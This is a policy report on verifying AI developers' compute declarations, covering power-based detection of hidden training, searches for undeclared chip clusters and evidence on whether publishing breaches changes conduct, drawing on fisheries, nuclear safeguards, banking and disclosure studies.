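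Electricity readings need to be backed by other checks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone could, in the worst case, miss more hidden work than the chips' entire declared capacity. Adding other checks, such as re-running declared work, reduced this to about 6% of declared capacity at best.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers that work largely independently. The table lists what each layer could reveal about a false report and the layer's main weakness.

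| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Hackers have broken similar features, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that does not fit the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use or other readings that do not fit the declared jobs | Readings are imprecise, and analysing them takes separate trusted computers |
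| Whistleblower programmes | False entries that employees know about | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the developer would not volunteer | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The layers of detection that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper introducing Gemini lists 1,254. Many of these people might notice a false report about their work. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing.

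The chip-based layer would be the most exact but is the furthest from use. Petrie and colleagues propose a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could certify that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. The United Nations brief found that expert opinion on checks between rival states ranged from two years away to impossible.

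Extra layers of checking help only if they cover the way a developer cheats. Three independent layers, each with a 50% chance of catching the same false entry, would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But a developer can choose where to cheat. If a regulator would catch 95% of false entries, 90% of unreported jobs on known chips and 30% of hidden data centres, a rational developer would build a hidden data centre, and the effective chance of detection would be 30%. Under Becker's condition, the penalty would then have to be more than 3.3 times the gain. Spending more on testing reports would not lower that figure, because the search for undeclared facilities would still be the weakest check.

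### Checking a chip by its electric current

Much of the early evidence for physical sensors comes from tests on single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 AI chip while it ran 17 models. They trained software on labelled examples of training, inference and other work. The software distinguished training from the other workloads with 97% accuracy on model families left out of those examples, but did much worse against some attempts to disguise training until they added a second test.

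In November, Kimpson (2026) reversed the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using software that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. A regulator would not need to predict how a developer might disguise forbidden training, because any disguise would have to resemble the declared work to avoid being flagged.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows, computed 25 features of each and scored how unusual each window was compared with a reference set of permitted recordings. Kimpson used separate recordings to set the alarm threshold at a score that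 95% of permitted windows did not exceed.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. Kimpson measured this on recordings made while the method was in development, so it is weaker evidence than a result on fresh data.

A stricter test used recordings from a later day, in which declared text generation was interspersed with training episodes lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The system raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows, which overlapped and started one second apart. It detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. Detecting every episode matters more to a regulator than this speed, since a useful training run lasts for weeks.

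The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The system raised none during the 0.475 hours (about 28 minutes) when the chip was generating text. That period is too short to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour on a busy chip, or about one every ten minutes.

The reference recordings determine whether the system works. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the system stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, a failure an inspector would notice immediately. When training contaminated the recordings, the system could miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. To an inspector, this failure looks the same as compliance.

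Kimpson's main remedy is for inspectors to control and witness the reference recording, so that the developer cannot train a model during it. Inspectors can also run known training to see whether the alarm sounds. This test would have exposed one faulty configuration that missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, because it flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training. But with some corrupted references, undisguised training set off the alarm while disguised training did not, so the test work has to resemble the hidden work that inspectors are worried about.

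An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declaration. The system was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged training whose results the chip discarded, so an alarm does not prove that anyone has produced a better model. A regulator would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, and could not penalize anyone based on the alarm alone.

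### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters (weights) and ran on one chip. Leading developers train far larger models across many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nobody has shown that the current is equally distinctive in those systems, or that one probe could monitor several chips at once. The test also didn't include disguises that adapt to the detector, which a determined developer would use.

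False alarms would increase with the number of chips. At the rate Kimpson observed, one per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone, but nobody knows how well that would work, partly because a fault or a change in customer demand could trigger alarms on many chips at once.

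The list of permitted work would also grow. Inspectors would need to record every declared workload repeatedly, because current patterns vary from day to day. In one of Kimpson's checks, using a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Repeated recording might be manageable for a service that runs a few models, but a research team that starts hundreds of new experiments a week would constantly produce patterns that no inspector had recorded.

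*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how to detect training with a power meter on the whole building, without a probe on every chip. The method works because chips in a large training run usually work in step. The chips all calculate, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less, and repeat the cycle roughly once a second. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to follow this cycle. Text generation has no common rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

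In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues gave one in October, but only for simulated data centres. When the developer did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would mean about three false alarms per building each day. By combining observations over a day, the researchers could reduce the rate to 0.1%, or about one false alarm in 1,000 days, and still catch at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried.

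In small training experiments, that disguise also forced the developer to use 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The extra compute reduces G, the gain in Becker's condition, and raises the chance of detection. If the 87% detection rate held in practice and every detection led to punishment, a penalty about 15% larger than the remaining gain would be enough to deter the breach.

It is too early to rely on the 87%, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips and chose the strength of the simulated inference signals themselves. In their model of a whole data centre, one job takes 90% of the computing power, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would find a small training run in a building that mostly serves customers. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, and the detector may miss training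 that does not keep its chips in step.

Enforcing a share cap requires telling permitted training from forbidden training, and neither method can do that. A developer allowed to spend 15% of its compute on capabilities research will train models lawfully every day. The sensors are better suited to a site that the developer has declared as serving customers only, where any training would be a breach. A regulator could require developers to keep such sites separate from their research clusters, then put power meters on the customer sites and send auditors to examine the research clusters' job logs. FlashProve or a similar system could spot-check which model the customer sites were running.

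## Finding what was never declared

Sensors and compute accounting can test only the chips that a developer has declared, so neither would reveal a whole cluster (a group of chips linked to work together) that the developer had left off the register. The problem also arises within a single training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether measurements of a run are complete unless they know which chips were in the cluster.

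To find an undeclared cluster, a regulator needs a second list from someone other than the developer. Fisheries researchers and nuclear inspectors have had to look for similar independent lists in their own fields.

### Fishing vessels that do not broadcast

Many ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position, mainly to avoid collisions. Researchers have used these automatic identification system (AIS) signals to map the world's fishing, but vessels that don't broadcast are missing from the map. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma et al., 2024) measured how many were missing.

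The researchers started with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021, which show ships at night and through cloud. Software picked out points much brighter than the surrounding sea, and a neural network discarded false detections and estimated each vessel's length. They then used 53 billion positions broadcast by ships through AIS (the Automatic Identification System) to work out where each broadcasting vessel would have been when the satellite passed, and matched vessels to radar detections by position and length. Another network separated fishing vessels from the rest based on each vessel's length and surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the distance from port.

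Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels matched no public broadcast, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. These percentages don't measure lawbreaking, because countries exempt many vessels from broadcasting. Satellites also receive the signals poorly in some Asian waters, so a vessel there may have broadcast without appearing in the broadcast data.

The missing vessels were concentrated in Asia. Radar images showed 70% of fishing vessels there, whereas AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do about the same amount of fishing. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, and nobody had mapped it before. An AI register could mislead in the same way. If the most cooperative companies registered first, a regulator might conclude that they owned most of the chips.

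A coverage rate from one area may not apply to another. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) found that vessels not broadcasting their positions accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Radar is a good source for the second list because a hull reflects it even when the captain wants to avoid detection. Paolo and colleagues' method detects more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but far fewer of the smaller ones. A small boat without a transmitter is therefore likely to be missing from both lists.

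A regulator could use the same kind of comparison to estimate how complete a register of AI clusters is. Suppose the register lists 80 clusters, and chip sellers' records show 50, of which 40 are on the register. If those 50 are typical, the register covers 40 ÷ 50 = 80% of all clusters, and the true total is about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. But they may not be typical, because an owner who hides a cluster from the regulator may also have bought the chips from a seller who keeps no records. That cluster would be on neither list, and the estimate would overstate how complete the register is.

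### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared, at the sites they had declared. Iraq had accepted these inspections, but after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country had been developing nuclear weapons at undeclared sites, as Goldschmidt (2008) recounts in *IAEA Safeguards*. According to Hirsch (2004), the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

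Analysts helped to find Iraq's undeclared enrichment work by studying aerial and satellite images, which led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had taken equipment from one of its enrichment sites. In June 1991, the chief inspector talked with Iraqi military authorities after they had denied his team access to sites (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). Iraq then promised full access, and in July it declared enrichment work that it had previously left out. The images showed where to look, but the inspectors still needed to get in, and they had unusual powers because Iraq had just lost a war.

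Over the next two years, the IAEA's governing bodies confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in countries that sign it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a country must report its trade in listed equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, and its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Inspectors can also ask to visit a location to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that they can do so at short notice and take environmental samples at declared and undeclared sites.

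The IAEA's Additional Protocol binds only countries that agree to it. The IAEA has limited ability to detect undeclared activity in countries that have not agreed, according to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry.

Most of these powers would be useful for AI. Trade reports could reveal a chip purchase that the buyer left off the register, and short-notice visits could show where the chips went. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for AI, because a training run leaves no residue in the building, while nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors detect long afterwards. If the owner removes the chips before an inspector arrives, the inspector has to rely on invoices, electricity bills and witnesses.

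### How many European data centres reported

The European Union already requires data centres to report their energy and water use if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first round, in 2024, drew reports from 770 data centres, about 35% of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The share was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable reports.

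The 35% is a poor measure of compliance, because nobody knew how many data centres had to report. No country could give the total number within its borders, so the assessment relied on industry sources and a directory that data centres join voluntarily. It also could not establish how many of the estimated 2,199 data centres were above the reporting threshold. Of those that reported, 608 were above it. Compliance was therefore 28% if every data centre in the estimate was large enough to be covered, and 55% if half were. The European Union had a reporting duty and a database, but no separate list of covered data centres to check the reports against.

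The consultants attributed the missing data mainly to the scheme being new and to operators having technical trouble or filing late, rather than to concealment. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for submitting their data, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* also reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data.

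Shared buildings caused a problem that an AI register would also face. More than half of the data centres that reported were colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling for customers' machines. The landlord may not know what those machines do, or may have promised to keep it confidential. An AI register should therefore require the landlord to report the building's power capacity and each tenant to report its chips, so that the regulator can compare the two. It would also need to define a data centre, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the questions governments would still have to settle.

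Coverage may improve as operators get used to the annual May 15 deadline. In September 2026 the Commission proposed giving each reporting data centre a label that grades its energy and water efficiency, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). If the labels were public, a neighbour or customer could notice that a large data centre had none.

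### Who could supply a second list

The most detailed plan for finding unregistered AI chips comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would likely cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. A regulator with a more modest goal could use many of the same information sources.

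| Source | What its records could reveal | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and sellers | Who bought chips, and how many | Smuggled or privately resold chips |
| Cloud companies | Who rented chips, and for how long | The real customer behind a front company |
| Electricity suppliers | Sites that use more power than their stated business needs | Small clusters and sites that generate their own power |
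| Satellite observers | Large buildings with heavy cooling and electrical equipment | Small clusters and the owner of the chips |

Sales records are the best place to start, because a few companies make most AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from the companies that build chips into servers. They rate these records as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters equivalent to 1,000 H100s or more, and somewhat useful for clusters as small as 16.

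Suppose sellers have delivered 2 million H100-equivalents to a country. Registered clusters contain 1.88 million, small owners below the reporting threshold have 50,000, and recyclers have certified the destruction of 40,000. That leaves 30,000 chips, or 1.5%, unaccounted for. Under the assumptions used earlier, those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. The regulator should therefore judge the gap by what the missing chips could do together rather than by their share of the total.

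An owner might explain such a gap by claiming that the chips broke. The draft treaty therefore counts a broken chip as working until officials have certified its destruction. It also requires two weeks' notice before anyone moves AI chips, to keep the register current. Smuggling is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how little is known about chips that leave the recorded market. A company that designs chips for its own use, as Google does, would also leave no ordinary sales record, so the regulator would have to ask the factory that made them.

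Cloud companies could identify the people who use chips without owning them. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not completed the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and their experience suggests that a name and address are not enough. Two companies with different names may have the same owner, and a regulator unaware of this will treat one large customer as two smaller ones. Cloud companies would have to ask who ultimately controls each account, at least for customers who rent thousands of chips.

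Electricity suppliers and satellite observers can help find large sites even if the owner hasn't bought or rented anything through normal channels. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs at least 70 megawatts. Its transmission lines, substations and waste heat are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues consider satellites very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100.

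Large data centres use similar amounts of power to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, so inspectors would have to visit some of these plants to check that nobody had converted them. Inspectors also can't tell from satellite images or electricity bills who is using the chips, which is the strongest reason to combine them with sales and cloud records. Employees could fill some of the remaining gaps by reporting what they see, since a large data centre needs electricians and cooling engineers as well as AI researchers.

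### Thresholds and splitting

Any register needs a minimum size, or regulators would have to record every gaming computer. A minimum size also gives owners a reason to stay just below it. American banks face the same problem. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, so a customer who wants to avoid a report may split a large sum into smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made it an offence to split a transaction for that purpose. Banks must also add up the cash transactions they know a customer has made in a day, and report suspicious patterns of smaller transactions.

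The offence was hard to prove at first because the law punished only wilful violations. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a casino in Reno to pay part of a gambling debt. The casino told him it would have to report the payment, so he went to several banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for splitting later that year, as the Massachusetts legislature had removed "wilfully" from its ten-hour law in 1879.

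A broad rule against splitting can also harm people with nothing to hide. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses that had regularly deposited less than $10,000 at a time, even when the money came from lawful sales. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A university that buys 15 chips because it can afford only 15 should not have to prove that it wasn't evading the rule.

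Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Each country would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft also prohibits countries from breaking up or concealing clusters to avoid registration, and from rotating smaller groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

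The proposed treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s because of how long forbidden training would take on fewer chips. It would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban most runs above 10^24. With efficient, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An unregistered group could therefore do some training that the coalition would want to monitor, but would be too slow to do most of the training the treaty bans. The chip threshold is strict because the treaty's training limits are far below those in existing laws.

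A threshold as low as 16 H100s makes the search much harder. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would need two years to find the rest. Most chips are in relatively few large data centres, so authorities would register most chips long before they found most clusters. This timetable is an estimate, as no country has attempted such a search. Europe's first reporting round is a reason to doubt it, because after a year the authorities still had no reliable count of buildings that used at least 500 kilowatts, while 16 H100s use only about 11 kilowatts.

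Training spread over smaller sites weakens any rule based on cluster size alone, so Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends requiring registration when a cluster exceeds a limit on either throughput or memory. A regulator could also apply the threshold to the total number of chips a developer owns or rents across all sites. To match a cluster of 100,000 H100s without exceeding 16 at any site, a developer would need 6,250 sites. Each site might escape notice, but the chip makers' records would show an enormous number of purchases, provided the sellers knew who the final buyers were.

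### Chips rented abroad

A national register of clusters covers the machines in one country, but a compute cap applies to a developer that may use machines in several. Suppose the developer in the earlier example rents 20,000 H100-equivalents abroad and leaves them out of its compute-use report. Even a complete register at home would not list them, and they would give the developer 6.7 million GPU-hours a fortnight, more than its capabilities allowance of 5.04 million.

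The law could require the developer to report every chip that it or its subsidiaries use anywhere. But to check the report, the regulator would need records from the foreign cloud company, which has no duty to provide them unless its own government agrees. The American proposal of 2024 would not have helped, because it covered foreigners who rented from American providers rather than Americans who rented abroad.

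Tax authorities address a similar problem through the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify account holders who are tax residents of another country, and the banks' own government passes the details to that country every year. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. Governments could exchange cloud records in the same way. If a foreign provider told its government that it had rented 20,000 chips to the developer, that government could tell the developer's regulator, which would check whether the compute-use report included them.

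The agreement would need to include every country with enough chips to matter, because a developer could move its rentals to one that refused. Fewer countries have that many chips than have banks, since large data centres are expensive and most of their chips come from a few suppliers. Those suppliers' governments could make participation a condition of buying chips. Scher and colleagues go further and would deny AI chips to countries outside their treaty.

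### State-run facilities

A government that wants to hide its own data centre controls many of the institutions that would normally expose it. It can tell the electricity company to withhold the bills, exempt the site from registration and prosecute employees who talk about it. The European duty to report energy use already exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection. There may be good security reasons for this, but a foreign government reading the database cannot tell how much compute is exempt.

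Scher and colleagues acknowledge that convincing one country that another had no secret AI project would be a significant challenge. They place some hope in sales records, because even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That argument is weaker for a country that can make its own chips. The draft treaty would therefore also require tracking the production of new chips, and would allow foreign inspectors to check samples of sales data and interview people in the industry.

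When one country tries to verify another's register, the authors rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. They give whistleblowers the same rating for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, because even a secretive state project employs many people. That rating seems optimistic for small clusters, which a few trusted employees could run. It also assumes that whistleblowers can safely contact someone abroad.

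If these sources pointed to a hidden site, foreign inspectors would still need access to it. The draft lets one country request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another. A council whose first members would be the United States and China must approve the inspection, and the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either country could block a search of its own territory.

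## When publishing a breach changes conduct

Even a true and complete report changes a developer's conduct only if someone reads it and can leave the developer worse off than if it had complied. A regulator can fine the offender or stop the work. Other readers have less predictable powers. Workers can complain, organize or leave, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares. Competitors can report the offender to the regulator, but they can also commit the same breach. Journalists don't penalize the developer themselves, but they can tell people who would never open a register about the breach.

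Legislators and regulators have tried publicity with several of these readers in mind, and researchers have measured what happened.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever a workplace's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and the industry's trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

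The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because a factory fined $41,000 had probably broken the rules about as badly as one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to measure how publicity affected other workplaces. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Workers there also suffered fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release.

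That figure applies to the offender's neighbours. Safety+Health applies it to the offending employer as well, but Johnson distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect on the firm in the news, from general deterrence, the effect on firms that want to stay out of the news. General deterrence makes a press release so cost-effective because one offender may have dozens of neighbours.

Researchers can observe compliance only at workplaces that inspectors visit, a difficulty Johnson works through in his *Online Appendix*. If a press release prompted workers at well-run plants to ask for inspections, inspectors would see safer plants than before and record fewer violations, even if no plant had changed. The fall in injuries makes this explanation less likely, since an injury can happen whether or not an inspector has visited.

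Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety mainly because they feared a costly reaction from their workers. A worker who reads that an employee was maimed at a nearby plant may ask about the guard on his own machine, or join a union. The American Economic Association points out that unions and local newspapers have both declined, so the effect could be smaller today. Johnson thinks it is an open question whether social media can replace them.

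### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on their latest hygiene inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5%. Before the grades were displayed, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5%. Their most famous finding, a 20% fall in hospitalizations for foodborne illness, made restaurant grading the standard example of disclosure that works.

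Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the hospital records in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the records did not support the 20% figure. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

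Suppose that hospital cases fall from 100 to 80 in Los Angeles and stay at 100 in northern California. Grading seems to have prevented 20 cases. But if cases also fall from 100 to 80 in a neighbouring county that made no changes, grading may have prevented none. Ho and colleagues ran this comparison as a placebo test and found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties as in Los Angeles. They also objected that the original analysis left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella, and that a few outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospitalizations, so a short period of data could easily produce a false result.

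In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. However, they conceded that the fall was pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California, and statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of the south. The southern comparison matters most because those counties shared the outbreak. Grading may still have prevented some illness, since Ho and colleagues say that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

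The rise in inspection scores is also ambiguous, because an inspector may be tempted to give a restaurant the one extra point it needs for an A. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The evidence best supports the narrower finding that diners respond to a grade they can see.

The grade's visibility matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one were less likely to get a second. Purchase intentions may not match actual purchases, but the lower likelihood of a second alert suggests that owners noticed. Diners can act on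 an alert immediately by choosing another restaurant, and they have a personal reason to do so.

### Overdue results from clinical trials

Drug companies and universities used to leave many disappointing trials unpublished, and nobody outside could tell which were missing. Registers solve part of this problem by recording a trial before its results exist. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and generally to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. An outsider can therefore use the completion date in the register to check whether the results are late.

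Medical journals did much to fill the register. In 2005 the editors of leading journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered at the start. Deborah Zarin and colleagues reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months, a 73% increase. The editors had no legal power, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals, and the editors could check the register before accepting a paper.

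Nobody had similar power over the posting of results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American rules. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and, counting late postings, for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. In an earlier study of the European Union's register, Goldacre and colleagues found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due, with a rate of 68% for commercial sponsors and 11% for the others.

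Goldacre's group also runs a website that lists every overdue American trial by name. It shows how much the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty for most sponsors, could have collected in fines. The agency may charge up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, starting 30 days after it notifies a sponsor. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.35 million. But the FDA issued its first formal notice, to Acceleron Pharma, only in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It later issued a handful of others, and no fine was publicly known by the end of 2024.

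Under Becker's deterrence condition, even a large fine has little effect if nobody expects to pay it. Even so, the FDA's warnings seem to have worked. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross found in 2021 that the agency had sent only a few dozen preliminary letters over about eight years, and that most recipients then submitted the missing results. In Britain, a parliamentary committee told universities in 2019 that it might question those with poor records, and many uploaded overdue results. Both groups had been openly breaking a public rule, and they acted when someone with authority wrote to them by name.

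### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these schemes to a disclosure rule for AI. The city council passed it in 2021 to regulate software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, and invites the public to report employers that have not complied on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

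The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate an employer for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5.

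#### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the postings in late 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

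| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. A crowd-sourced list included only 25 companies by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

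The figures do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore owe an audit when another using identical software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and does not have to tell anyone. Law360 reported that most of the city's employers had "opted out of complying", but the researchers could not have known that.

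Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing posting. The table's second column adds whether the employer would be in breach.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
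| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably not |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that hadn't. They found no posted audit for 373 of the 391 employers. If 5% of those 373 used a covered tool, about 19 were in breach, and if 40% did, about 149 were. The public record gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

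Asking the employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. If many others did the same, the law changed their conduct without leading them to post anything, so the count of audits understates its effect.

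#### Why employers might stay silent

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The audited tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. It did not reply when the researchers asked why.

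The penalties help explain this. A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day, so one continuous violation could cost an employer at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year. The law does not make clear whether each tool, job or applicant counts separately. Publishing a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more. An employer with a bad audit might therefore rationally break the disclosure law to lower its risk of being sued for discrimination. Employers with good audits have less to fear from publishing them, so the public sees mainly the good ones.

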